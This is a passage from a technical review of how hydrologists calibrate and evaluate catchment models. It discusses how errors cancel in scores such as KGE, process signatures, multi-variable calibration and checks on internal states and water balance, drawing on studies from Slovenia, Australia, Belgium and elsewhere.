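KGE(B) = 1 − √(0.01² + 0.11² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.84,

where the terms under each root are the shortfalls in r, α and β, in that order.

Much of the gap comes from the total volume. A's errors of −25% and +20% average out to −2.5%, so β is about 0.98. B has only one error and nothing to offset it, so its average error is −12.5% and β is about 0.88. A's oversized second flood also restores the overall spread of the flows, bringing α close to 1.

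A has a lower correlation than B, 0.96 against 0.99, but this hardly affects its KGE because the formula squares the shortfall of 0.04, leaving only 0.0016 under the root. In NSE the same shortfall enters unsquared, through the term 2α(1 − r), and lowers the score by about 0.08. A therefore has an NSE of about 0.92 and B about 0.96, which ranks them correctly. The three terms in NSE always add up to the mean squared error, so whatever A gains in volume and variability it loses in correlation. Cancellation over time cannot raise NSE, because squaring makes every daily error positive before the errors are summed.

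The modified index of agreement, d₁, also ranks the two correctly. It uses absolute errors:

d₁ = 1 − Σ|Q_sim − Q_obs| / Σ(|Q_sim − μ_obs| + |Q_obs − μ_obs|).

Cinkus and colleagues then tried 130,321 combinations of errors in the two floods, with each flood ranging from about 0.44 to 2.3 times its true size. Whenever the first flood was wrong, KGE and all six variants they tested were highest for a simulation with an opposite error in the second flood, whereas NSE and d₁ were always highest when the second flood was right. The Liu mean efficiency, which combines only β and the product rα, was the worst of the variants. If the two floods are identical, a simulation that makes the first half its true size and the second 1.5 times its true size gets a perfect 1. Errors can also offset each other in other composite scores, such as one that combines flow with soil moisture or one that averages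 an AI system's marks on several criteria.

The same reversal occurred with real data from the Unica springs in Slovenia, which drain about 820 km² of karst, a limestone landscape where water travels through fissures and caves. Cinkus and colleagues compared a bucket model with a neural network over one year that was not used to calibrate either model. The KGE and NSE values below are calculated from their components.

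| Model of the Unica springs | r | α | β | KGE | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket model | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The bucket model greatly overestimated the floods of February and September, underestimated the May peak and missed two small floods entirely, yet its mean flow was almost exactly right. Its total absolute error was about 16% larger than the network's. Cinkus and colleagues judged the network better, though they concede that this judgment is partly expert opinion. They deliberately chose a bucket simulation with conspicuous cancellation, so the case doesn't show how often this happens.

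The network's higher NSE isn't conclusive either. Its flows vary 22% too little, and NSE penalizes too little variation less than too much. At a correlation of 0.95, this error lowers NSE no more than varying 12% too much would.

One remedy is to give the correlation more weight. Gupta and colleagues allowed for weights when they introduced KGE, but modellers have rarely used them. At the Unica springs, the network scores higher than the bucket model once the shortfall in r counts four times as much as the others. Cinkus and colleagues advise choosing the weights to suit the model's purpose. The modeller needs to choose them in advance, as with limits of acceptability.

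Another remedy is to report the components separately. *Mean squared error, deconstructed* (Hodson, Over and Foks, 2021) argues that a composite score has no clear interpretation even when its components do. The paper "deconstructs" the errors of three streamflow models at 1,021 US gauges into parts that represent distinct concepts, such as season and variability. Separate reporting removes the arbitrary weights, but errors can still cancel within a component, as in the two-flood example, where A still looks better than B on β alone.

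### Signatures tied to processes

A year before KGE appeared, Gupta, Wagener and Liu raised a more basic objection to single scores in *Reconciling theory with observations* (2008). Determining ten unknown parameters takes at least ten independent pieces of information, and a single score supplies one. Simulated and observed flow also both rise when it rains, so a good match may reveal little about what happens to the water before it reaches the river. They called it "a lazy approach to science" to settle for equifinality before properly testing how far models and data disagree.

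They proposed to compare signatures instead. A signature is a pattern in the data that hydrological theory ties to a particular process, so that a mismatch suggests which part of the model to examine. Hydrologists had worked this way by hand before computers made automatic calibration easy. Three common signatures are:

- The runoff ratio, which is total river flow divided by total rainfall. It depends on how much water evaporates or leaks away.
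- The slope of the flow duration curve. To draw the curve, a hydrologist sorts the daily flows from highest to lowest and plots each against the percentage of days with at least that much flow. A steep middle section suggests that much of the rain reaches the river quickly, and a flat one suggests a steady supply from groundwater.
- The recession, or how flow declines after rain stops. If a store releases a fixed fraction of its water each day, flow falls as Q(t) = Q₀e^(−t/k), where Q₀ is the flow at the start of the decline and k measures how slowly the store drains. A model whose k is too small empties its groundwater too fast.

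*A process-based diagnostic approach to model evaluation* (Yilmaz, Gupta and Wagener, 2008) applied the idea to a US National Weather Service model that divides a basin into grid cells. The project's final report, *Parameterization and Parameter Estimation of Distributed Models* (Gupta and Wagener, 2008), describes the procedure. On the Blue River basin, the team first looked for gross errors in the data and starting conditions, then worked from long timescales to short ones. They used the percentage error in total flow to test the water balance, and the slope of the middle section of the flow duration curve to test how the model divides water between fast and slow routes. For timing, they found the delay in hours that gave the highest correlation between rainfall and flow.

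To learn which parameters controlled each signature, they varied the parameters one at a time and then in random combinations. Three evaporation parameters largely controlled the total flow. Six that affect percolation, the downward movement of water through the soil, controlled the slope. Timing depended mainly on two parameters. One of these, the size of a store in the upper soil, was also among the six that controlled the slope, so a modeller who adjusts it to correct the timing also changes the slope and may then have to compensate elsewhere.

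Experiments like this show how the model responds, but the catchment may respond differently. A signature identifies a single process only if no other process in the model can change it. In GR4J, for example, both evaporation and groundwater exchange change the runoff ratio, so the ratio alone cannot be used to tell them apart.

### Wrong internals behind matching signatures

Some signatures are totals over time, so errors can cancel in them as they do in KGE. In the two-flood example, the runoff ratio is 12.5% too low for the better simulation but only 2.5% too low for the worse one. The flow duration curve discards the dates, so a model that produced all the right flows on the wrong days would match it perfectly. Modellers can reduce this problem by calculating signatures separately for each year or flood and by adding a measure of timing, as Yilmaz and colleagues did.

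Errors that cancel inside the model are harder to expose. A streamflow signature is calculated from the flow record (and sometimes rainfall), so two models with identical simulated flows and the same rainfall have identical signatures, even if water takes different routes inside them. Streamflow signatures therefore cannot detect parameter errors in the calibration null space either. They can recover information that a single score averages away, but only if the flow record contains it. In the worked example from the first section, the true catchment and the wrong model both have a runoff ratio of 0.4 in the calibration period.

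Shafii, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *A diagnostic approach to constraining flow partitioning in hydrologic models*, found what appears to be such a case in Florida. They calibrated HYMOD to one catchment using daily and monthly NSE and five signatures, including the runoff ratio, the middle slope of the flow duration curve and the base flow index, which is the share of river flow that a numerical filter attributes to slow sources such as groundwater. The calibrated models had high NSE and matched all five signatures, but they sent too much water over the surface and too little through the ground for a place with sandy soils.

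The base flow index probably matches despite this because the filter uses only the shape of the flow record. If a model's surface route drains slowly enough, the filter will count some of that route's water as base flow.

Shafii and colleagues judged the internal flows against an empirical scheme that the hydrologist L'vovich published in 1979. The scheme divides each year's rain into quick flow and water that soaks in, then divides the soaked-in water into slow flow and evaporation. They fitted it to 42 years of rainfall and streamflow and used its 95% prediction intervals as acceptance bounds. When they replaced the five signatures in the calibration with these bounds, HYMOD's internal flows improved but still fell outside the bounds.

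They then changed the equations to allow more reservoirs on the fast route, a nonlinear base flow and a correction factor for evaporation. When they calibrated this version to the L'vovich scheme, nearly all its internal flows fell within the bounds, although evaporation was still not entirely satisfactory. When they calibrated it to the usual signatures, the internal flows were only slightly better than before. NSE was about equally high in both cases, including in a separate five-year validation period. Neither NSE nor the signatures gave a modeller much reason to choose the calibration with the more plausible internal flows.

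The evidence against the original HYMOD is indirect, because nobody measured the routes the water took. The L'vovich scheme also depends on a filter that splits the observed flow into quick and slow parts, so an error in that split would shift the bounds. Shafii and colleagues say their method's biggest limitation is that it assumes the scheme is correct. They would use isotope measurements of the water instead where those exist.

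## Calibrating against several kinds of observation

Two internal errors that leave river flow unchanged can still show up in other measurements, as they did in measured evaporation in the worked example. Modellers use this idea in multi-criteria calibration, where they look for parameter values that make a model match several kinds of observation, such as flow, evaporation and the amount of water stored in the ground.

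*Toward improved calibration of hydrologic models* (Gupta, Sorooshian and Yapo, 1998) made an early case for this approach. Catchment models were growing more complicated, and several hydrologists had begun to doubt that the usual search for one best parameter set was still worthwhile. In response, the paper argued that calibration inherently has several objectives, and that any calibration method must explicitly allow for errors in the model itself. Its case study suggested that calibrating to several objectives can also provide useful information about a model's limitations.

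### Ways of combining the criteria

An objective function, such as NSE or KGE, reduces the mismatch between simulation and observation to one number. A modeller with two kinds of observation has an objective function for each, and the parameter set that is best for one is rarely best for the other.

Reversing the worked example shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose that the real catchment evaporates 450 mm a year and leaks 150 mm, so that 1000 mm of rain again leaves 400 mm of flow. The model, however, has no leakage term. Its only parameter is evaporation e, and its flow is 1000 − e. The errors are then

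flow error = |600 − e| and evaporation error = |e − 450|.

No value of e makes both errors zero. Lowering e from 600 toward 450 reduces the evaporation error and increases the flow error by the same amount. Every value from 450 to 600 is therefore Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other value reduces one error without increasing the other. If the modeller adds a leakage term, e = 450 with 150 mm of leakage makes both errors zero and becomes the only Pareto-optimal solution. A wide range of Pareto-optimal solutions is therefore a sign that the equations and the data conflict.

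The Pareto set may contain hundreds of models, and a modeller who wants fewer can combine the errors into a weighted sum. With squared errors, a weight w on flow and 1 − w on evaporation, the best value is

e = 600w + 450(1 − w).

Equal weights give e = 525, which makes both flow and evaporation wrong by 75 mm. The result depends on the weights, which the data don't determine. With absolute errors and equal weights, every e from 450 to 600 gives the same total error of 150 mm. A modeller who keeps all the top-scoring models then has simulated flows from 400 to 550 mm, although the flow record alone would have fixed the flow at 400 mm.

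Another common formula measures the distance from a perfect result:

combined score = 1 − √[(O₁ − 1)² + (O₂ − 1)²],

where O₁ and O₂ are the scores for the two variables and 1 is ideal. KGE has the same form, and the combined score shares its weakness. A model that scores 0.9 on flow and 0.3 on evaporation gets 0.29, exactly as much as a model that scores 0.5 on both.

With separate thresholds, a good fit to one variable cannot make up for a poor fit to another. The modeller sets a standard for each variable and keeps only the parameter sets that meet every standard. In the reversed example, a flow error of at most 20 mm requires e between 580 and 620, and an evaporation error of at most 50 mm requires e between 400 and 500. No value meets both standards, so the modeller rightly rejects the model, because it omits a real process. If some parameter sets pass, they belong to both groups of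 behavioural sets, so their predictions cannot spread more widely than those of either group.

### Which second variable helps

A new observation exposes a compensating error only if the error changes the simulated value of that observation. In the original worked example, the model evaporates 450 mm instead of 600 mm and leaks the other 150 mm, so the error is δθ = (−150, +150). If the row vector h contains the sensitivities of the simulated value to evaporation and leakage, the error shifts that value by hδθ.

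| New observation | h | Shift, mm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Flow from a second gauge at the outlet | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| Evaporation estimated as rain minus flow | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Evaporation measured directly | (1, 0) | −150 |
| Leakage measured directly | (0, 1) | +150 |

The second row, rain minus flow, is misleading because it is named as a second variable but includes any water that leaked away as well as what evaporated. A modeller who calibrates to it is using the flow record twice.

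Water storage data can reveal that a model has substituted leakage for evaporation, but only if the two differ in seasonal timing. Over a full year, the substitution leaves the water balance unchanged. Suppose that two thirds of evaporation occurs in the summer half of the year, that leakage is steady, and that the model matches the flow in both halves. Real evaporation then removes 400 mm in summer, while the model removes 300 mm by evaporation and 75 mm by leakage. Modelled storage therefore falls 25 mm less than it should, a signal only a sixth as large as in direct measurements of evaporation.

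### Studies in which extra data helped

Some useful observations are too vague to enter a formula as exact numbers. Seibert and McDonnell (2002), in *On the dialog between experimentalist and modeler in catchment hydrology*, call these soft data. They built a model with three stores for Maimai, a closely studied research catchment in New Zealand. When they calibrated it to flow alone, NSE reached 0.93, but the model did poorly on other criteria, such as how much of a flood peak was new rain rather than water already in the ground. They then added measured groundwater levels and a set of soft criteria, each of which graded a simulated quantity from unacceptable to fully acceptable according to what the field workers believed. NSE fell to about 0.84, but the simulated share of new rain improved markedly and the uncertainty in the parameters fell by 60% on average. Seibert and McDonnell considered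 the lower NSE worth accepting for a more realistic model. However, they used the same field knowledge to calibrate the model and to judge the result.

Rakovec, Kumar and colleagues (2016) had a more independent check in *Improving the realism of hydrologic model functioning through multivariate parameter estimation*. They worked on 83 European river basins with mHM, a model that divides a basin into grid cells. They calibrated it once to flow alone and once to flow plus changes in total water storage from GRACE, a satellite mission that detects moving water through its effect on Earth's gravity. Adding storage did not significantly worsen simulated flow, and it improved flow in dry periods. It also brought simulated evaporation closer to estimates derived from FLUXNET, a network of towers that measure water vapour rising from the land. Neither calibration had used those estimates. A compromise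 between flow and storage could have raised the combined score without making the model more realistic, but there would have been no particular reason to expect it to improve a third variable.

The statistical evidence was weaker for the gain in evaporation than for the gain in storage. Rakovec (2016), in *The mesoscale hydrological model (mHM)*, a seminar talk on this work, gives p-values of 0.04 and 0.03 for two measures of the evaporation fit, against about 0.0001 or less for storage. The team also ran each basin's parameter set in all 83 basins, for a total of 6,889 tests. The p-values for both variables then rounded to zero, but they overstate the certainty because the tests reuse the same 83 basins and parameter sets.

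Rakovec also compared the water's routes under the two calibrations. Standardised daily anomalies in the two versions had a correlation of 0.99 for total flow, 0.92 for the quick component and 0.89 for the slow one. Storage data therefore changed how the model produced the flow much more than they changed the flow itself, as expected if the original calibration had left a trade-off between the routes. Nobody measured the routes, so the comparison does not establish that the new division is right. Because the storage data were monthly averages, they improved the flow only over months or longer, mostly through the slow groundwater store.

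In *Improving the Predictive Skill of a Distributed Hydrological Model*, Dembélé, Hrachowitz and colleagues (2020) calibrated 36 parameters of mHM for the Volta basin in West Africa, which covers about 415,600 km² and has few reliable gauges. One calibration used flow at 11 gauges, and another added satellite estimates of evaporation, soil moisture and water storage. Satellite products often disagree on absolute amounts but agree on which places are wetter or drier, so the team scored only the spatial pattern for evaporation and soil moisture. Their pattern score has the same form as KGE, with three components: the rank correlation between simulated and satellite values, the ratio of their coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean), and a measure of how well standardised values match cell by cell.

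The results for 2009–2012, which the team did not use for calibration, were as follows.

| Variable and measure (1 is ideal) | Calibrated to flow | Calibrated to flow and satellite data |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, mean KGE | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Storage, median correlation | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Soil moisture, median pattern score | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Evaporation, median pattern score | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Dembélé and colleagues report a 105% gain in the soil moisture score, but the percentage is so large only because the original score was close to zero. For flow, mean KGE fell from 0.67 to 0.55 in the calibration years, but the gap shrank to 0.03 in the later years, so part of the advantage of flow-only calibration did not carry over to new years. Dembélé and colleagues attribute most of the apparent loss to flow-only calibration accepting poor models in the first place.

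They also calibrated the model with one data set left out at a time. Removing satellite evaporation lowered the score for the simulated pattern of evaporation only from 0.46 to 0.45, whereas removing storage lowered it to 0.35. Storage data were therefore more useful than satellite evaporation data for simulating that pattern, possibly because the model already took a pattern of vegetation from leaf-area data and the satellite evaporation added little. Removing soil moisture hardly affected simulated storage, probably because the GRACE signal already includes soil moisture. Flow data were still essential, since mean KGE for flow in the later years was only 0.02 without them.

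Pattern scores can miss compensating errors, because multiplying evaporation by the same number everywhere leaves all three components of the score unchanged. The wrong model in the worked example evaporates 25% too little. If it did so in every grid cell and lost the surplus water through leakage, its pattern and flow scores would both be perfect.

### Twelve catchments where extra data widened the range

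The studies of Europe and the Volta compared single calibrated parameter sets, so they could not show whether the extra data narrowed the range of acceptable models. Earlier studies of that range had mixed results. Adding water-table data narrowed the range of simulated flow in a Catalan catchment but widened it in a Norwegian one, and adding maps of saturated ground made no significant difference in a Czech one. *Multivariate calibration can increase simulated discharge uncertainty and model equifinality* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 2026) lists these cases and tests the question systematically. Pool, Fowler and colleagues say that until recently they too would have expected more data to narrow the range.

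They used SIMHYD, the seven-parameter model from the original work on flux maps, in 12 Australian catchments. The catchments span five climate zones, with mean annual rainfall from 510 to 3200 mm, and were chosen for their nearness to towers that measure evaporation. For each catchment the team drew 100,000 parameter sets, ran the model with each, and scored every run in three ways:

- The flow score was O_Q = 0.5(KGE + KGE₀.₂) − 5|ln(B + 1)|^2.5. KGE₀.₂ is KGE calculated on the fifth root of the flows, which gives low flows more influence. B is the relative error in total volume. An excess of 10% costs only 0.014 points, but an excess of 50% costs 0.52.
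- The evaporation score was O_ET = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)²], calculated on the square roots of monthly evaporation. It omits the ratio of means because evaporation data often have large errors in total volume.
- The combined score was the distance formula given earlier, with O_Q and O_ET as the two scores.

For each score, the team kept the 100 best parameter sets. They measured flow uncertainty as the gap between the highest and lowest of the 100 simulated flows at each time step. They measured the spread of the water's routes by dividing the triangular flux map into 100 cells and counting how many contained at least one of the 100 runs.

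The parameter sets that were best for flow simulated evaporation only marginally better than an uncalibrated model did. Selecting parameter sets by the combined score made the evaporation simulations much better and the flow simulations slightly worse. Pool and colleagues say that if they had looked only at performance, they would have concluded that the model had become more realistic.

The range of simulated flow, however, grew in 11 of the 12 catchments, generally more for low flows than for high ones. The filled area of the flux map grew in 10 catchments, by 2 to 27 percentage points. The largest increase was at Litchfield, in Australia's tropical north, where the area rose from 14% to 41%. The runs that best simulated flow there generated it mainly from interflow and baseflow, but the combined selection also included runs with a large share of overland flow, the paper's term for infiltration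 excess.

Cow Bay was the exception. Its range of simulated flow narrowed on average, and the filled area of its flux map shrank by 22 points. But the smaller area was not contained in the larger one, which means the combined score had selected different models, whereas evaporation data could have simply eliminated some of the models that fit the flow.

### Two groups of good models that do not meet

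Extra data narrow the range if some parameter sets are good for both variables and the modeller keeps only those. To check whether such sets existed, Pool and colleagues plotted the 100 best sets for flow and the 100 best for evaporation on all 21 pairs of SIMHYD's parameters. In 11 catchments, the two groups lay in separate regions for at least one pair, and typically for several. At Litchfield, for example, they separated on the two parameters that control how fast water enters the soil. At Robson Creek, the groups overlapped in every pair but separated when the team considered three parameters together.

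One such plot is enough to show that two groups share no parameter set, because groups that do not overlap in a plot of two parameters cannot overlap in the full seven-dimensional space. But two groups can overlap in every two-parameter plot and still have no parameter set in common, as Robson Creek illustrates.

Some parameter sets must rank best on the combined score, and here those were compromises. They lay across or between the two groups, and many belonged to neither. The tied values between 450 and 600 in the reversed example are compromises of the same kind. Most parameters in SIMHYD directly affect runoff, so when compromises are spread through parameter space, the simulated water also takes many different routes. The two groups implied very different catchments. Parameter sets selected by evaporation alone often favoured overland flow, while those selected by flow favoured interflow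 and baseflow.

The separation of the regions is the important result, because a small sample could easily contain no shared parameter sets by chance. If the two scores were unrelated, each of the 100 best sets for flow would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among the 100 best for evaporation. The expected number of shared sets would be 0.1, so about nine times in ten there would be none. With ten million parameter sets and the same top 0.1%, the expected number would be ten. A modeller who finds no overlap in a small sample should therefore plot the groups, or search the space between them, before blaming the model.

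### Four ways to select a model

Pool and colleagues point out that their result depended on two choices that they had not made with this problem in mind. A modeller can judge the variables together or separately, and can keep a fixed number of parameter sets or demand a preset standard. These choices give four designs:

| | Keep the best 100 | Demand a preset standard |
|---|---|---|
| One combined score | 100 compromises | Probably none pass |
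| A separate test for each variable | No set is in both lists | No set passes both tests |

Only the top left design, the one they used, always returns models. It selects the best 100 however bad they are, so its output can't show that the calibration failed. The two designs with separate tests would have returned no models because of the lack of overlap.

An empty result is useful to a modeller looking for structural error. It means that SIMHYD can reproduce the flow with one set of parameter values and the evaporation with another, but that the calibration found no single set that reproduces both. The combined score hides this conflict by spreading the error over both variables, whereas separate tests reveal it.

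The design with a combined score and a preset standard is less dependable than the table suggests, because whether it returns nothing depends on how strict the standard is. Under the distance formula, a standard of 0.25 would accept a model that scores 0.9 for flow and 0.3 for evaporation. A separate standard of, say, 0.6 for each variable would reject that model.

Pool and colleagues suspect that other researchers have already had this problem. A study that finds no acceptable models looks like a failure, so researchers may have changed the thresholds, data or parameter ranges until some models passed, then reported only that version. That would explain why few papers mention groups that do not overlap. This is a guess, since abandoned calibrations leave no record, but modellers who widened their limits of acceptability faced the same temptation and reported the change.

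### Bad data or a strict threshold

Measurement error can also make the calibrated values disagree. If an instrument in the original worked example underestimates evaporation by 150 mm, a correct model without leakage will need e = 600 to match the flow and e = 450 to match the faulty measurement. A modeller could then reject the correct model.

To test this possibility, Pool and colleagues repeated the experiment with different evaporation data. The first version used satellite-based estimates for roughly 2003–2014, and the second used tower measurements for roughly 2011–2022. The two sources have different weaknesses. Satellite estimates cover whole catchments but can be far off in total volume. Tower measurements are accurate but represent only their immediate surroundings, and some of the towers stood outside the catchments. Whichever source was used, the groups of parameter sets did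 not overlap, and the flux maps were similar. Errors in river gauges should also differ from one station to the next, but the conflict appeared in all 12 catchments. Pool and colleagues conclude that data quality alone cannot explain the result.

That argument is convincing for errors in measured evaporation and flow, but weaker for errors in the weather data. Both versions took rainfall and potential evaporation from the same Australian data set and used the same method to estimate potential evaporation. If that method gets the seasonal pattern wrong, SIMHYD could simulate evaporation badly everywhere, whichever measurements the team compared it with. Repeating the experiment with another estimate of potential evaporation would test this.

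The threshold is a more serious alternative explanation for the lack of overlap. Keeping the best 100 of 100,000 runs is strict, and Pool and colleagues acknowledge that a looser threshold might have produced an overlap. They decided against one because accepting more parameter sets quickly widens the parameter ranges and worsens the fit. Over all 100,000 runs, a better flow score tended to go with a worse evaporation score in eight of the 12 catchments, which is some evidence that the conflict there does not depend on the threshold. The other four catchments did not show this pattern, so the evidence for a conflict there depends more on where the threshold is set.

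A top-100 list is also unrelated to the size of the measurement errors. The hundredth-best run for flow may be far more accurate than the gauge can verify, in which case there is no physical reason to reject the next thousand runs. The experiment shows that SIMHYD cannot be near its own best for both variables at once, but some parameter sets might still be acceptable for both. Limits of acceptability derived from data errors would settle whether any are, and Pool and colleagues suggest including them in a thorough test. The disagreement about overland flow could point to the way SIMHYD represents the soil, but they say that identifying the fault would take a much more comprehensive analysis.

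A modeller who wants to use non-overlap as a test for structural error could proceed as follows:

1. Set limits of acceptability for each variable.
2. Draw parameter sets from wide ranges, run each once, and record which limits it meets.
3. If no set meets all the limits, sample more densely between the groups that meet each one, or use a search algorithm that maps the Pareto set.
4. If there is still no overlap, repeat the test with other measurements and other weather data.
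5. If the conflict remains, change the equations and see whether an overlap appears.

The last step matters because a conflict is much better evidence if it disappears when the modeller adds a missing process. In the reversed example, adding leakage removes the conflict completely. But the new process needs independent support because it also adds parameters.

A model can pass this test and still contain compensating errors. Suppose it sends 50 mm too much water to the river through the soil and 50 mm too little through the groundwater. If the timing is similar, both flow and evaporation can match their measurements. To detect the errors, the modeller would need an observation that depends on the route, such as the water table level.

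## Measuring intermediate states and correcting one part at a time

A modeller who has measurements of evaporation, snow or soil water can calibrate to river flow alone and then compare the other measurements with the model's states and fluxes. The parameters are then not a compromise between fitting the flow and fitting the other measurements, so the comparison shows what the flow record left undetermined. The modeller can also replace a simulated value with a measured one and see how the simulated flow changes.

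### Twelve models of one river

*Behind the scenes of streamflow model performance* (Bouaziz, Fenicia and colleagues, 2021) tested the hypothesis that models with similar flow scores work in similar ways. It compared 12 models of the Ourthe, a tributary of the Meuse that drains 1,607 km² of the Belgian Ardennes. Eight research groups calibrated the models to the river's flow, using the same weather data, calibration years (2004–2007) and two scores. The scores were NSE for flow and NSE for the logarithm of flow, which gives low flows more influence. The models had between 3 and 20 calibrated parameters. Bouaziz, Fenicia and colleagues ran them on to 2017 and compared five internal states and fluxes.

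The flow record gave little reason to reject any of the 12 models. Over 2008–2017, every model had a median above 0.7 on both scores, and median annual flow was within 6% of the observed value. But the models differed widely internally.

| Quantity | Range across models | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total evaporation, mm per year | 507–707 | 578 |
| Evaporation of intercepted rain, mm per year (4 models) | 100–340 | 189 |
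| Days per year with stored snow (7 models) | about 28–90 | 28–62 |
| Capacity of the root zone, mm (10 models) | 74–277 | none |

The two evaporation estimates come from GLEAM, which calculates evaporation from satellite and weather data. Bouaziz and colleagues made the snow estimate by judgment, based on weather records and on how well each model's snow days matched satellite images.

Interception gives the clearest case of compensation. Leaves catch some of the rain, which evaporates without reaching the soil. GR4H, the hourly version of GR4J, evaporates 100 mm a year this way, and the Danish model NAM evaporates 340 mm. Both models evaporate roughly 525 mm a year in total, so GR4H must take about 425 mm from soil and plants, while NAM takes about 185 mm. Evaporation reduces the river's flow by the same amount whether the water comes from leaves or soil. Since the two interception figures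 differ by 240 mm, at least one is wrong by 120 mm or more, and an error of almost the same size in the rest of that model's evaporation hides it.

The models also disagree about snow, but snow is a small part of the Ourthe's water balance, so a model can simulate it badly and still score well on flow without a second error to compensate. Errors within the snow results also partly cancel, because a false alarm offsets a missed day in the total. All seven models simulated fewer snow days than the satellite detected. NAM, M4 and M5 came closest, with roughly 90 a year, which Bouaziz and colleagues still judged too many. These three models missed about 29% of the observed snow days, and about 32% of the snow days they simulated were false alarms.

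During a dry spell in September 2016, the root zone, the layer of soil from which plants draw water, was about 1% full in M5 and about 24% full in GR4H. Evaporation in M5 almost stopped for days at a time, including the whole week from 9 to 15 September. Bouaziz and colleagues consider this unlikely in a catchment that is nearly half forest, and satellite images showed no sharp loss of greenness. Yet the two models ranked first and second of the 12 for flow, and both stayed close to the observed flow during the dry spell. M5 could do so because a separate, slow groundwater store continued to feed the river.

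That slow store distinguishes M5 from M4. Adding it improved the fit to flow, but calibration divided the available storage between the new store and the root zone, so the root zone ended up smaller and ran dry more often. A modeller who looked only at flow would have counted the new store as a clear improvement. Bouaziz and colleagues take this as a warning that a parameter value that suits one model structure may be wrong in another, because the surrounding parts have changed.

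Total water storage hardly separated the models. The simulated monthly changes had rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.80 with those from the GRACE gravity satellites, and every model reproduced the larger seasonal swing in the neighbouring Semois catchment. This agreement is weak evidence that the models' internal workings are right. The models all received the same rain and most lost similar amounts to the river and the air, so their totals had to rise and fall together. They differed in how they divided the total among their stores. Jetten, Alkema and colleagues (2014), in *Equifinality*, describe the same effect in flood models. Only one reality leads to a particular pattern of flooding across a landscape, but several can produce the hydrograph at the outlet and many more can produce the total discharge.

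Bouaziz and colleagues ranked the models on eight criteria, three from the flow record and five from internal states and fluxes. No model did well on all of them. NAM, wflow_hbv and PRESAGES had the best median ranks, although they came third, fourth and ninth for flow. The overall ranking needs caution because a model that omits a process avoids a poor rank for simulating it badly. PRESAGES, for example, has no snow or interception module, so it could not be ranked on those two criteria. Bouaziz and colleagues describe the overall ranking as only an indication and recommend the separate rankings for finding faults. They rejected none of the models, because they considered the satellite data too uncertain to justify a hard threshold.

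### Water pressure and the age of water

Measurements in the ground can be more direct than satellite estimates. In Ebel and Loague's comparison of five model versions, only one had a positive score for soil water pressure, and it was not the one that fitted river flow best. Ebel, Loague and colleagues (2008), in *Physics‐based continuous simulation of long‐term near‐surface hydrologic response*, tested a model of this detailed kind over a longer period at Coos Bay, an experimental catchment in Oregon. They simulated 1990 through 1996 continuously, using a setup they had developed and tested in an earlier study. The simulations could not adequately reproduce the measured water pressures. Even if the river flow is right, such an error matters on steep ground, where high water pressure can set off landslides.

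Tracers show how long water stays in the catchment, which flow and pressure measurements do not. Rain raises the pressure in wet ground and pushes out water already there, so the water that makes a river rise within hours of rain may have fallen years ago. The flow record therefore gives little information about how much water the ground holds in total.

A single store is enough to demonstrate this. Suppose that a catchment's flow averages 400 mm a year and declines after rain with a time constant of 30 days. The water that drives the flow then averages 400 × 30/365, or about 33 mm. If there is no other water, the average drop stays for 30 days. If another 767 mm lies below the level at which the store drains, and mixes fully with the water above, the flow is exactly the same but the average stay becomes

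(33 + 767)/400 = 2 years.

Isotopes can distinguish the two cases. Some water molecules contain heavier forms of oxygen or hydrogen, and their share in rain rises and falls with the seasons. Mixing in the ground damps this cycle before it reaches the river. For a steady, fully mixed store with a mean stay of τ years, the ratio of the seasonal swing in the river to the swing in the rain is

1/√(1 + (2πτ)²).

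The ratio is 0.89 for a stay of 30 days and 0.08 for two years. Researchers could distinguish such models with a few years of samples but not with a century of flow data.

Vaché and McDonnell (2006), in *A process-based rejectionist framework for evaluating catchment runoff model structure*, tested a series of increasingly complex distributed models. They ran each model with many random parameter sets and compared the results with measured flow and with residence times estimated from isotopes. Only the most complex model reproduced both. It included an explicit volume for the unsaturated soil above the water table and an effective porosity, the share of the ground's volume through which water can move. Residence time also narrowed the range of parameter values in the models that passed.

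This result complicates Kirchner's advice to use fewer parameters. The simpler models failed because they lacked something needed to reproduce the residence times, and no parameter values could supply it. The extra parts give a model more ways to fit, but here a second kind of data helped to constrain them. The residence times were estimates, since nobody can time a drop of water through a hillslope, so Vaché and McDonnell treat them as soft data.

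### Checking that the water adds up

One internal check needs no new field data at all. Over many years, the water that enters a catchment model should roughly equal the water that leaves it. Pellicer-Martínez, Gomariz-Castillo and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of the goodness of fit in hydrological modelling*, point out that the usual scores do not enforce this, because they look only at the outlet. They define an inner balance error,

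ε = (ΣP − ΣET + ΣQ_up − ΣQ_sim) / ΣQ_obs,

where P is rainfall, ET is simulated evaporation, Q_up is any inflow from an upstream catchment, and the sums run over the whole simulation. A positive ε means that the model is accumulating water and a negative one that it is releasing more than it receives. The error need not be exactly zero, because a record may begin in a wet period and end in a dry one.

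In the worked example, where the model evaporates 450 mm of the 1000 mm of rain and sends 400 mm to the river, ε is 150/400, or 37.5%. That model loses the remaining 150 mm as leakage. A model with no leakage term can instead accumulate the same water in its groundwater store, which would add 1.5 metres of nonexistent water over ten years. The flow can still look right throughout if the store drains slowly enough. The opposite error also happens if nothing limits the store's initial water, because calibration can set a huge starting reserve that the model draws down year by year.

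Pellicer-Martínez and colleagues use ε to reduce the fit score:

NSE* = NSE × exp(−α|ε|).

With α = 4, an error as large as the whole river flow brings the score close to zero. The 37.5% error in the worked example multiplies the score by 0.22, reducing an NSE of 0.90 to 0.20.

Pellicer-Martínez and colleagues applied this to the headwaters of the Tagus in Spain (about 10,000 km²), using a monthly water balance model. In some catchments, the model's groundwater store steadily gained or lost water. Calibrating to NSE* instead of NSE fixed this in most of them. They attribute the remaining imbalances to data errors that are probably related to groundwater flows. The region's limestone aquifers extend under neighbouring river basins, so the model's surplus may well correspond to water that really leaves underground. If so, the check has correctly detected a missing process, but the penalty alone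 cannot add that process to the model.

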